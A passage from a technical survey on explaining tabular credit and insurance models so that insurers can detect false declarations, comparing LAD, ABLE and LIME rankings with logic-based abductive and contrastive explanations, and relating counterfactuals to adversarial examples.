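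Steps 3 to 5 have a related problem. Renard and colleagues want the touchpoints to trace the closest boundaries, but their printed outline never filters touchpoints by distance, so every touchpoint contributes P inputs to the tree, however far it is from the application.

The insurer described earlier accepts applicants when income in thousands plus half the years of employment is at least 40. For an applicant who declares an income of 38 thousand and 6 years of employment, a support point with an income of 39 thousand and no employment gives a touchpoint at 38.5 thousand and 3 years. In the original units, this touchpoint is 3.04 away from the application, while the nearest boundary point is 0.894 away.

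The distance does no harm for this insurer because the boundary is straight, so its slope is the same everywhere. If the boundary bends, the distant parts influence the tree as much as the near ones. LAD could then hide locally important features, much as LIME does.

### The number of queries

Renard and colleagues used N = 1,000 and M = 100, so the segments alone take 100,000 queries for one application. Labelling the inputs around the touchpoints takes another 1,000 × P. The paper doesn't give P, but a value of 10 would add 10,000 queries. Finding the 1,000 support points also takes queries, because some of the inputs drawn will have the wrong class. If 30% have the right class, this takes about 3,300 queries. Under these assumptions, the total is roughly 113,000.

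A company that runs its own model can evaluate it this many times. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used a random forest with 200 trees, the same number as Renard and colleagues. One explanation from KernelSHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its features using a formula from game theory, took about 60,000 evaluations of the forest and about 2.5 seconds, which suggests around 5 seconds for LAD. An outside auditor who has to submit applications through an online form could not submit that many.

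Repeatedly halving a segment locates a crossing to within 1/128 of the segment's length in seven queries, so 1,000 segments would take 7,000 queries instead of 100,000. If a segment has several crossings, halving finds one of them, but not necessarily the nearest.

### The German Credit experiment

Renard and colleagues trained a random forest with 200 trees on 70% of the German Credit records. They then ran LAD on 250 test applications, with a surrogate tree at most five splits deep, and measured how often the tree and the forest agreed on 1,000 random nearby points. The radii for these points are printed as 0.05% to 0.5% of the distance between the application and the test data. Laugel and colleagues write 0.05 to mean 5% of that kind of distance, so the intended range was probably 5% to 50%.

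For comparison, they used a black-box attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker queries the classifier on a small set of inputs and trains a substitute model on the outputs. The attacker then creates new inputs by moving the old ones in the directions that change the substitute's output fastest, queries the classifier again and retrains the substitute. The resulting model imitates the classifier as a whole and isn't focused on any one application.

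On average, LAD's trees agreed with the forest more often than the substitute did at small radii. The difference disappeared as the radius grew.

This is a fairly weak test, because a model fitted near an application should do better there than a global one. The experiment also leaves out LIME and LS, a method that largely the same group presented in the same year. It omits the simplest baseline too, a model that gives every input the same class as the application. In any ball too small to reach the boundary, that model always agrees with the forest. Renard and colleagues don't report how many balls contained both classes, so some of the agreement at small radii may have nothing to do with the boundary.

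### The altered age

The paper's one worked case is the 47-year-old who writes 46. LAD received the altered form and produced these importances:

| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Credit amount | 0.43 |
| Credit history | 0.28 |
| Age in years | 0.10 |
| Housing | 0.09 |
| Foreign worker | 0.07 |

Renard and colleagues describe age as highly important and conclude that LAD would lead an expert to check it first. But age ranks third in importance, far behind the first two features and barely ahead of housing. An expert who worked down the list and had time for only two checks would have missed the lie.

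They also argue that age is "the first one a client could easily manipulate". That is a sensible point about applicants, because the lender already knows the credit amount, which the applicant has asked for, and can often get the credit history from a credit bureau. But the algorithm does not make this judgement, so a person has to look at the list and cross out the first two features. In this case, the people who did so already knew which value they had changed.

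Resubmitting the form with an age of 47 reveals the problem in a single query. A tester who doesn't know where to look could try the next value up and down for each of the dataset's 20 features, which takes about 40 queries. LAD probably ranks age so low because importance measures how much a feature helps the tree separate the classes around all 1,000 touchpoints, not how close the boundary is. Most of the segments leading to those touchpoints change many features together.

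The paper doesn't report a detection rate, and a single constructed case can't provide it. Measuring it would require altering many applications, running LAD on each and counting how often the altered feature appears among the first few on the list. Three features picked at random from 20 include the altered one 15% of the time, so finding it in third place once is weak evidence.

### After 2018

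Renard and colleagues planned to test thoroughly how far LAD helps to detect adversarial examples generated by attack methods. No such evaluation seems to have appeared. Laugel's thesis, defended in March 2020, lists the LAD paper among joint works that it does not cover. Three of the people who developed LAD co-wrote a 2021 paper with Poyiadzi and others, but it studies surrogates in general, on small datasets. Poyiadzi and colleagues refitted a surrogate 500 times on fresh samples to see how much its coefficients varied, and the same check would improve LAD.

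The closest successor is ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues. It adds a little noise to the application to create 150 neighbours, then uses one attack to move each neighbour just across the boundary and a second to move it just back. This produces 150 pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a linear model to them as the surrogate.

Khadka and colleagues tested several attacks, including HopSkipJump, which needs only to query the model. The table compares the HopSkipJump version with LIME for three neural networks trained on credit card default data. Fidelity here is R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the network's probabilities exactly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting their average. Stability compares the five most important features before and after a small random change to the application, and is 1 when they are the same.

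| Network | Fidelity, LIME | Fidelity, ABLE | Stability, LIME | Stability, ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (ordinary network) | 0.412 | 0.948 | 0.800 | 0.883 |
| TabNet | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| TabTransformer | 0.385 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

ABLE had a large lead in fidelity on two of the networks, but it may have had an easier test. Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from that method's own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within a small distance of the application, while LIME's came from much wider sampling. They did not include LAD in the comparison or test whether any of the methods helps to find an altered value.

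In the TabTransformer row, LIME listed the same five features every time, although its linear model fitted the network badly. An insurer that checked only whether the lists were stable would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Faithful surrogates with unstable rankings

A surrogate can also fit perfectly and still produce an arbitrary ranking. In the earlier example with four declarations, the model accepts an applicant with a stable job (J) and either savings (S) or no earlier default (D). A small decision tree can reproduce this rule exactly, so its local fidelity is 1. It splits first on J, which has the highest information gain. S and D then have equal gains because they play identical roles in the rule, so their order depends on how the software breaks the tie.

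If the tree splits on S next, the shares of the total information gain are 0.57 for J, 0.16 for S and 0.26 for D. If it splits on D next, the shares of S and D swap. An expert with time for two checks would therefore verify J and D in the first case, and J and S in the second. Even a perfect fidelity score would not show that this choice depends on the order of the splits. When two features are nearly tied, small differences between random samples can also change which one the expert checks.

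Repeated runs of LIME suggest that the top of a feature ranking is usually more reliable than the rest. Patel ran it several times on the same 120 census records without changing anything. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and in the typical comparison the three most important features stayed the same.

Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of a broad age band. With three bands of equal width, LIME's coefficient for age changed by about three times the usual difference between two runs. The median R² of LIME's surrogates fell only from 0.545 to 0.544, so the quality of the fit did not reveal that the explanation had changed.

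In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose a way to decide how far down a feature ranking can be trusted. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input and record how each feature's importance varies. A ranking is *k-stable* if the importance distributions of its top k features overlap so little that their order is reliable. On random forests for four datasets, SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, was at least as stable as LIME on 74% to 100% of the inputs.

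For two features whose importances follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, Conti and colleagues calculate the separation as

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ,

where Δ is the difference between the average importances and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A value of 0 means complete overlap and 1 means none. In LAD's worked case, age and housing differ by 0.01. If their importances also varied by 0.01 between runs, d would be about 0.55, and housing would come out ahead of age in roughly one run in four. Credit amount and credit history differ by 0.15, so with the same variation their order would be practically certain. Renard and colleagues give only one set of importances, so the real variation is unknown.

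Evidence from credit data supports the same conclusion. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared variable rankings across different models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest variables tended to keep their ranks, while the ranks of those in between varied a lot.

On German Credit itself, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rates LIME as the most stable of the methods it compared. Conti and colleagues got a different result using other data and another measure. But LIME's ten most important features included only six of SHAP's ten, so someone working from one list would check some features that the other method ranks lower. Rerunning either method would not show which list is more useful.

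The repeated runs above all start from the same input, but a defence has to explain the declared input, which may differ from the true one. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, measure how much an explanation changes when the input does. They add random noise in proportion to each value, similar to rounding an income on a form, and recompute the importances. Their score is 1 minus the average change in the importances, relative to their original size, with more weight on the leading features. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5% of the weight. If an explanation scores badly, a small lie might itself push the altered feature down the list of facts to check.

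### Importance and ease of lying

Even a faithful and stable ranking only shows which features separate accepted from rejected applications among those similar to the given one. The insurer also needs to know which false statements would have got the application accepted and how easily the applicant could have made them.

A single importance score doesn't show whether a higher or a lower true value would lead to a rejection, or how large the lie had to be. An importance of 0.28 for credit history could mean that one late payment would reverse the decision, or that only a long series of defaults would. The score also doesn't show who supplied the value, what it would cost to forge the evidence, or what it would cost the insurer to check.

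For each fact the applicant supplied, an insurer could query the model to find the smallest change to that fact alone that turns the acceptance into a rejection. Staff could then record how hard the fact is to fake and to verify. In the worked case, age would go to the top of the list because the applicant supplied it, a change of one year is enough, and an identity card can verify it. Credit amount would drop off the list, despite its importance of 0.43.

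Testing one feature at a time misses decisions that change only when two facts are false together, as in the earlier model made of two trees. For the applicant in that example, the list of single changes would be empty. LAD's segments change several features at once, so they can find such a combination, but LAD then reduces it to separate scores for income and employment. Those scores don't show that verifying either fact would be enough to rule out a false acceptance. Showing that requires a method that works with sets of facts.

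## Which checks are enough to rule out a false acceptance

With the two-tree model, one document can be enough to rule out a false acceptance. Suppose an applicant declares an income of 38 thousand and 6 years of employment. The model would reject this applicant only if the true figures were both below its thresholds. Either a payslip that confirms the income or an employer's letter that confirms the 6 years is therefore enough, even if the other figure is false.

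A *false acceptance* here is one that the model would not have given if the applicant had entered the true values. Ruling it out requires a guarantee that the model would accept every input consistent with the confirmed facts. Methods such as LIME and SHAP don't provide this guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation without such a guarantee that fitted both an approved loan and a declined one. Since about 2018, researchers have developed an alternative that uses logic to prove statements about a model's predictions.

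### Smallest lies and sufficient checks

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give the definitions. As before, κ(x) is the class that the classifier gives an input x, and v is the declared input. A set X of features is *sufficient* for the prediction if every x in the input space satisfies

(xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) ⟹ κ(x) = κ(v).

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its features.

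A set Y of features *can change* the prediction if some x in the input space satisfies

(xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A *contrastive explanation* is a set that can change the prediction but no longer can if it loses any of its features.

Both definitions have a direct meaning for an insurer, although Huang and Marques-Silva do not discuss dishonest applicants. Suppose the model accepts the declared input v, but the true input is t. The applicant misstated the features in which t differs from v, on purpose or by mistake. If the model would reject t, changing these features can change the prediction, so they contain a contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that an applicant could have misstated to gain acceptance.

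Suppose documents confirm every feature in a sufficient set. Then t agrees with v on that set, so the model gives them the same class and would have accepted the true application too. An abductive explanation is therefore a minimal set of facts that, once confirmed, guarantees that lies about the other features did not change the decision. Minimal means that no fact can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee, though a different set with fewer facts may exist.

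### The joint lie

The earlier model with four declarations requires a stable job (J) and either savings (S) or no earlier default (D), while home ownership (H) has no effect. For an applicant who answers yes to everything, the smallest sets of lies that would cause a false acceptance are {J} and {S, D}. The smallest lists of checks that rule out a false acceptance are {J, S} and {J, D}.

Confirming the job rules out eight of the ten possible true inputs that the model would reject. The other two have no savings and an earlier default, so confirming either the savings or the clean record rules out both.

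An insurer that changes one declaration at a time finds that only changing the job (J) leads to a rejection. Changing savings (S) alone leaves the applicant accepted because of the declared default history (D), and changing D alone leaves them accepted because of S. If the insurer then checks only the job, an applicant with no savings and an earlier default is accepted by lying about both.

Testing single changes is still useful, because if changing one fact alone can change the decision, that fact must be on every sufficient list. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) points out that the features that form a contrastive explanation on their own are exactly those that appear in every abductive explanation. In the German Credit example, changing the declared age from 46 to 47 reverses the decision, so every sufficient list includes age,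 which was third on the importance list from Local Adversarial Detection.

### Why the checks must meet every lie

A list of checks is enough to rule out a false acceptance if and only if it includes at least one feature from every lie that could have led to the acceptance.

1. Suppose the list includes no feature from some such lie. Then every fact on the list can be true while the applicant tells that lie. All the checks succeed, but the model has accepted someone it would have rejected. The list is not sufficient.
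2. Suppose the list is not sufficient. Then some possible true input agrees with the form on every listed fact, but the model would reject it. The features in which this input differs from the form make up a successful lie, and none of them is on the list.

Comparing the list with the smallest lies is enough, because every successful lie contains one of them. Conversely, the smallest lies are the smallest sets that share a feature with every sufficient list. In the example, {J} and {S, D} each share a feature with both {J, S} and {J, D}.

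This relation, called *hitting-set duality*, goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on finding the faulty parts of a system. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used it in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* to connect explanations with adversarial examples. They proved that if two rules hold for the whole model and guarantee different predictions, the rules contradict each other on at least one feature. In the model above, a stable job with savings guarantees acceptance, and an earlier default without savings guarantees rejection, so the two rules contradict each other on savings. The 2020 paper on "why" and "why not" proved the version for single decisions, and Huang and Marques-Silva extended it to lies of limited size.

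The relation also helps an auditor who can only query the model. Every lie a search finds is real, because the model gave two different answers. A list of checks that misses one of these lies can't be sufficient, so the known lies set a minimum number of checks. A list that catches all of them may still miss a lie the search didn't find.

### Limiting the size of the lie

The definitions so far allow a lie of any size. Huang and Marques-Silva add the condition ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε to both, so only inputs within distance ε of the form count. The proof above still works because it holds for any set of possible true inputs. The insurer can exclude impossible applications in the same way. If it doesn't, the list of checks may be longer than necessary, but it is still sufficient.

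Their example has three numerical features. The classifier gives class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The declared input, (1, 1, 1), gets class 1. Without a limit on distance from this input, changing any one feature alone can change the class. This happens if x₁ falls to 0, or if x₂ or x₃ rises above 3. The only abductive explanation therefore contains all three features.

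Suppose that the changes can add up to at most 1. If x₁ stays at 1, the sum x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3, which is less than 4, so the class stays the same. The abductive explanation therefore shrinks to x₁ alone, as it does for any limit above 0.5 and up to 2. Beyond 2, the explanation includes all three features again. At 0.5 or below, no change can affect the class, so the explanation is empty. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, note that this always happens when no adversarial example exists within the limit. For an insurer, an empty explanation means that no lie within the limit could have changed the class.

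The right list of checks can change completely as the error limit ε grows. Under the earlier rule, the insurer accepts applicants when income in thousands plus half the years of employment is at least 40. The table shows the results for the applicant with an income of 38 thousand and 6 years of employment, if each value can be wrong by up to ε in its original unit.

| Limit ε | Smallest lies | Smallest sufficient lists |
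|---|---|---|
| Up to 2/3 | None | No checks needed |
| Above 2/3, up to 1 | Income and employment together | Income, or employment |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Income | Income |
| Above 2 | Income; employment | Income and employment |

Checking employment alone is enough with a limit of 0.8, but not with a limit of 1.5, because a lie about income alone would then have worked. As Huang and Marques-Silva describe, every lie that works under one limit also works under a larger one, but a lie that needed two features under the smaller limit may need only one under the larger.

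The limit can also be on the number of false facts, which is the l0 distance. Izza and Marques-Silva show that a set of k features that can change the prediction corresponds to an adversarial example at l0 distance k. Testing one declaration at a time amounts to a limit of 1. If the applicant lied about at most one thing, {J} is the only successful lie in the four-declaration example, and checking the job is enough. But the insurer has no reason to assume that a dishonest applicant lied about only one thing.

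### Freeing one feature at a time

Huang and Marques-Silva's main practical result is that a robustness tool can compute a sufficient list. The tool has to decide whether an adversarial example exists within ε while some features keep their declared values. The algorithm is short:

1. Put every feature on the list.
2. Take one feature off, let all the features that are off the list vary, and ask the tool whether an adversarial example exists.
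3. If one exists, put the feature back. Otherwise, leave it off.
4. Go through the remaining features in the same way, trying each one once.

One pass is enough, because letting more features vary cannot remove an adversarial example. A feature that had to go back on the list early in the pass would still have to go back at the end.

The algorithm tries the four declarations in the order J, S, D, H. Freeing J makes a rejection possible, so the algorithm puts J back. Freeing S does not, so S stays out. Freeing D as well as S makes a rejection possible again, so the algorithm puts D back. Freeing H changes nothing. The result is {J, D}. If the algorithm tries D before S, the result is {J, S}.

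A tool that misses adversarial examples can make the list too short. Suppose the tool changes only one feature at a time. When the algorithm frees S and D together, the tool misses the rejection that needs both changes, so D stays off the list. The algorithm then returns {J}, and the joint lie is accepted. Growing Spheres and other random searches can also miss adversarial examples, so a list based on them is not guaranteed to rule out a false acceptance.

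A tool that runs out of time does less harm if it reports that it has no answer. In that case, Huang and Marques-Silva put the feature back on the list, as they would if the tool had found an adversarial example. The final list is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary checks.

When the model is large, these extra checks can make up the whole list. De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. On average, each explanation took more than seven hours to compute and listed 731 pixels. The verifier found no adversarial example for any of these pixels, and each was listed only because the verifier ran out of time.

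The alternative method marks a pixel as unknown when the verifier cannot decide, and lets it keep varying in later queries, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. Across only three images, the average time fell to 1.8 hours. The average list grew slightly to 733 pixels, but the verifier found an adversarial example for 467 of them. This distinction would show an insurer which checks guard against a known lie and which are there because the verifier could not decide.

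### Lists for image classifiers

Most recent work on speed uses images. The well-known system VeriX tests pixels one by one. *VeriX* (2022) reports times of about 175 seconds for a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and 854 seconds for a traffic sign from GTSRB. Its successor, VeriX+, makes two main changes, described in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024). It calculates how far each pixel alone could lower the predicted class's score and tries to free the least influential pixels first, which tends to give shorter lists. It also tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the test fails, which saves queries without changing the result. Wu and colleagues report up to 90% less time on MNIST and 38% shorter lists on GTSRB.

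In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) free many features at once without choosing an order beforehand. They warn against testing features separately and then freeing all the harmless ones, because two features can be harmless alone but critical together, as savings and the clean record are.

FAME instead uses a verifier's bounds to calculate the most each feature could contribute to a change of class. It frees a group of features only if their contributions total no more than the model's margin. In the income rule with a limit of 0.8, a false income could lower the score by 0.8 and a false employment record by 0.4. The margin is 1, so FAME could free either feature but not both. After each round it recalculates the bounds, which get tighter as fewer features can still vary.

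The table compares VeriX+ with the version of FAME that uses a fast approximate method to choose groups. The figures are averages over images that had an adversarial example within the limit.

| Network | VeriX+, features | VeriX+, seconds | FAME, features | FAME, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
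| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last, and gave shorter lists on all but the fully connected GTSRB network. For that network, Boumazouza and colleagues report a list of just 243 features after a single round. This is odd, because further rounds should only shorten a list.

FAME's bounds are approximate, so its lists may contain spare features. A VeriX+ list has none if its verifier answers every query, but FAME's lists can still be shorter, because a list without spare features isn't necessarily the shortest. On the convolutional MNIST network, running VeriX+ on FAME's list reduced it from 122 features to 114. Finding the shortest possible list is much harder, and the experiments in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) did not produce one for any MNIST image within an hour.

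An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even 122 pixels is about a sixth of the image. No office could verify that many facts about an applicant, and a pixel's value can't be confirmed with a document. These results mainly show that the methods are getting faster.

### Lists for credit models

Lists for credit data can be far shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) trained XGBoost models with 50 trees per class, each at most three splits deep, and computed every abductive and contrastive explanation for every record. The table shows the averages per record for the two lending datasets.

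| Dataset | Sufficient lists | Facts per list | Smallest lies | Facts per lie | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

An insurer could realistically make two checks, as in the Lending data. Checking seven or eight of the 20 facts in a German Credit application would be a lot for a routine case. But Ignatiev and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change, so their lists cover even extreme lies. A limit might shorten the lists, as it did in the three-feature example. The averages also include rejected applications, which an insurer would not need to check to rule out a false acceptance.

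The German Credit lies contain 3.6 facts on average, so a test that changes one fact at a time would miss many of them. Finding all the explanations for one German Credit record took about 750 queries on average, while the algorithm above needs 20 to find one sufficient list.

Random forests, which Renard and colleagues used, are harder to analyse completely. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) describes a way to turn a forest into a logical circuit that gives all of its explanations. The method worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. Renard and colleagues' forest had 200 trees.

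Exact explanations are also feasible for small neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva tested their algorithm on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier methods for exact explanations could handle only a few tens of ReLUs. The credit networks described earlier, with 112 and 450 hidden units, are similar in size but have more inputs and would need more queries. Huang and Marques-Silva allowed up to 80 minutes for each query, so a difficult credit application could still take hours.

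### Documents that show a slightly different value

An abductive explanation guarantees the prediction only for the exact declared value of each listed feature, so the guarantee does not cover a payslip that shows 37.6 thousand when the applicant wrote 38. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) instead gives each listed feature a range of values that preserves the prediction. In the income rule, if a letter confirms 6 years of employment, any income of at least 37 thousand is enough, so the payslip is sufficient. Computing such an explanation took about 7 seconds on average for forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets.

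If a check shows that a declaration is false, the insurer has to correct the form, query the model again and compute a new list. Suppose it checks J and D in the four-declaration example and discovers an earlier default. The model still accepts the corrected form because the applicant declares savings, but the smallest lies are now {J} and {S}. The insurer has already confirmed the job but still needs to check the savings.

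Even after every check on a sufficient list is confirmed, the true application may only just pass. In the model made of two trees, the declared values give a total of 3, but confirming only the income guarantees just 2 − 2 = 0, the lowest total that the model accepts, and confirming only the employment guarantees 1 − 1 = 0. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) lets the user demand a higher minimum score. Its algorithm also removes features one at a time, but after each removal it computes the worst score still possible and puts the feature back if that score is too low. If the insurer demanded a total of at least 1, it would have to check both income and employment. In the paper's experiments with boosted trees, such demands made the lists only modestly longer.

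### Forged documents, large lies and unequal costs

The guarantee assumes that documents confirm only true values. If the applicant can forge a payslip, checking the income doesn't rule out a lie about it. To withstand one forged document, the insurer needs at least two independent pieces of evidence against each successful lie. For {S, D}, it could check both the savings and the earlier loans. For {J}, it would need two independent proofs of the job, such as a letter from the employer and a tax record.

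Setting a limit on the size of lies assumes that applicants won't exceed it. A list of checks that covers errors of up to 10% in income may not be enough if an applicant declares five times their true salary. If the model is small enough, the insurer can avoid this assumption by computing the list without a limit. Otherwise, it can set a wide limit for facts that applicants can easily exaggerate and a narrow one where other records already make a large lie unlikely.

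The shortest list of checks isn't always the cheapest, because some facts cost more to verify than others. Suppose the smallest lies are {income, savings} and {income, debts}. The insurer can check either income alone or both savings and debts. If checking income costs €5 and the other checks cost €1 each, the longer list is cheaper.

The algorithm can try to free the most expensive features first, but this doesn't always find the cheapest list. Suppose checking income costs €5, and checking savings and debts costs €3 each. The algorithm frees income first and then has to keep savings and debts, for a total of €6, even though checking income alone would be enough. An insurer that has computed all the sufficient lists can add up the cost of each and choose the cheapest. For a typical German Credit application, that means comparing about 59 totals.

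## Why a prediction is fragile: a borderline case, a model error or a false input

For the German Credit applicant who declares an age of 46, every sufficient list of checks includes age, because the model would reject the same form with an age of 47. The list doesn't show why one year changes the decision. The applicant may be an honest borderline case, the model may be wrong about people of that age, or the applicant may really be 47.

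### Three causes and three responses

Wherever a lender draws the line, some truthful applicants are close to it. If the model's score changes gradually with age and this applicant's score is just above 1/2, the form and the model may both be right. More proof of the same facts won't help. This case needs human judgement, because a credit officer can consider things the form leaves out, such as a promotion that starts next month.

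A model can also change its answer because of an *artefact*, a pattern it has learned that the training data do not really support. For example, a random forest may have learned from a handful of old records to treat ages 46 and 47 differently. The applicant can do nothing about this, and the developers should repair the model.

If the applicant is 47, the declaration is false. The right response is verification, and an identity card is enough.

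These causes can occur together. Suppose a 47-year-old writes 46 on an insurance application, and the jump in the model's output between those ages is an artefact. Once the insurer corrects the age, the model rejects someone it perhaps should have accepted. An insurer that finds a lie should therefore still examine the model.

The robustness radius can be the same whether a prediction is fragile because of a borderline case, a model error or a false input. Freiesleben argues that the distance to a counterfactual can't measure how robust a tabular model is, because a nearby input may correctly belong to a different class.

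### How many fragile applications contain a lie

A small radius proves little about whether an applicant lied, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an insurer has accepted 1,000 applicants, of whom 2% lied, and that 90% of the liars and 10% of the honest applicants are near the decision boundary. Then 18 liars and 98 honest applicants are near it, so only about 16% of the applicants with a small radius lied.

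| | Near the boundary | Further away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

If the insurer flags everyone near the boundary, 18 of the 116 flagged cases (15.5%) are lies. If it treated the flag as proof, it would accuse more than five honest people for every liar.

The odds that a randomly chosen applicant lied are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Being near the boundary is nine times as common among liars as among honest applicants, so the odds that a flagged applicant lied are 9 to 49. Even odds would require either 10% of all applicants to lie or, if 2% lie, fewer than 2% of honest applicants to be near the boundary.

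The flag is still a good way to choose whom to check. The 116 flagged applications contain 18 of the 20 lies, while 116 applications picked at random would contain about two. An unnecessary request for a payslip does far less harm to an honest applicant than an accusation.

The assumption that 90% of liars end up near the boundary is the weakest one, because it requires them to tell lies barely large enough to succeed. If they exaggerate more and only 10% end up near the boundary, the flagged group contains 2 liars and 98 honest people. Liars are then 2% of the flagged group, the same share as among all applicants, so the flag doesn't help find them. An insurer can count how many applications are near the boundary, but to learn how many contain lies it has to verify a random sample, including some far from the boundary.

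### The same search for explanations and attacks

The search that finds these nearby inputs serves both explanation and attack. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben writes the shared problem as finding the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y).

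The first term keeps x′ close to the original input x. The second measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) work out when particular methods give the same answer. One comparison is between Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the boundary as if it were flat. For a score f(x) = w · x + b with its boundary at 0, DeepFool changes the input by

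−f(x) w / ‖w‖².

The counterfactual method, aiming for a score of 0, changes it by

−f(x) w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where λ is now the weight on distance. The two changes become equal as λ approaches 0.

The earlier income rule accepts applicants when income in thousands plus half the years of employment is at least 40. For the applicant with an income of 38 and 6 years of employment, f(x) = 1 and ‖w‖² = 1.25. Both methods subtract 0.8 from income and 0.4 from employment. The result, an income of 37.2 and 5.6 years of employment, is the nearest boundary point under l2.

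Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different λ for an exact match, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which appears to be a mistake. With λ = 5, as this formula gives here, the counterfactual method would change income by only 0.16 and employment by 0.08, and the model would still accept the applicant. The conclusion that the methods coincide still holds if λ is close to 0.

They also compare two methods that search within a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic records. C-CHVAE searches for counterfactual explanations and NAE for adversarial examples. The table shows how similarly the methods ranked the features by how much each was changed, where 1 means the same order. The classifiers are neural networks trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, and Adult, a set of census records.

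| Explanation method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wachter and colleagues | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter and colleagues | NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE | NAE | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An explanation method and an attack agree almost completely when they search in the same way, but much less when they don't. The experiment makes agreement easier by letting both kinds of method change every feature, whereas a tool that advises real applicants would hold some fixed, such as age.

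### Proposed differences and their hard cases

The most obvious difference between an explanation and an attack is purpose, since an explanation informs someone and an attack deceives a system. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than they own. If the bank instead told a rejected applicant that two more pets would have changed the decision, that would be a useful explanation, because it would expose a silly rule. The same input can serve both purposes, so Freiesleben wants a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

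Wachter and colleagues suggested that the measure of distance separates attacks from explanations, because attacks on images usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, while a good explanation changes few features. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that some attacks change only one pixel. Such a change is visible, but it explains nothing.

Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images don't describe a possible world because they are not realistic. Browne and Swift point out that such images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Realism is even harder to defend as a criterion for tabular data. NAE and C-CHVAE are both designed to stay close to real data, and their results are nearly identical. A form that gives an age of 46 is realistic whether or not the age is true.

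Browne and Swift answer that the features must mean something to people. A person can understand a decision that depends on income, but not one that depends on how red a particular pixel is. Freiesleben objects that researchers have designed attacks specifically for tabular data, where the features do have meanings, and have produced understandable counterfactuals for images. The false age is also a counterexample, because everyone understands what it means and it can still deceive the insurer.

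Freiesleben's main criterion, misclassification, is hard to apply here because the repayment label is missing, as described earlier. As a possible solution, Freiesleben suggests treating an adversarial example as a small change that shifts the prediction but is made to a feature with no causal effect on the outcome. This definition covers the pets example but not a false salary, because salary does affect whether people repay.

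Another, smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If two nearby inputs both reverse a decision and differ from each other only in gender, which the model ignores, showing the applicant the more distant one would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. By this standard, many results of Growing Spheres would not be counterfactuals, because its random search can miss the closest point. Freiesleben accepts that such results may still be relevant explanations.

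What matters to the insurer is the difference between the declared facts and the true ones, which no property of a nearby point reveals. Closeness to real data is still worth measuring, because it can help to distinguish artefacts from honest borderline cases.

### Justified and unjustified counterfactuals

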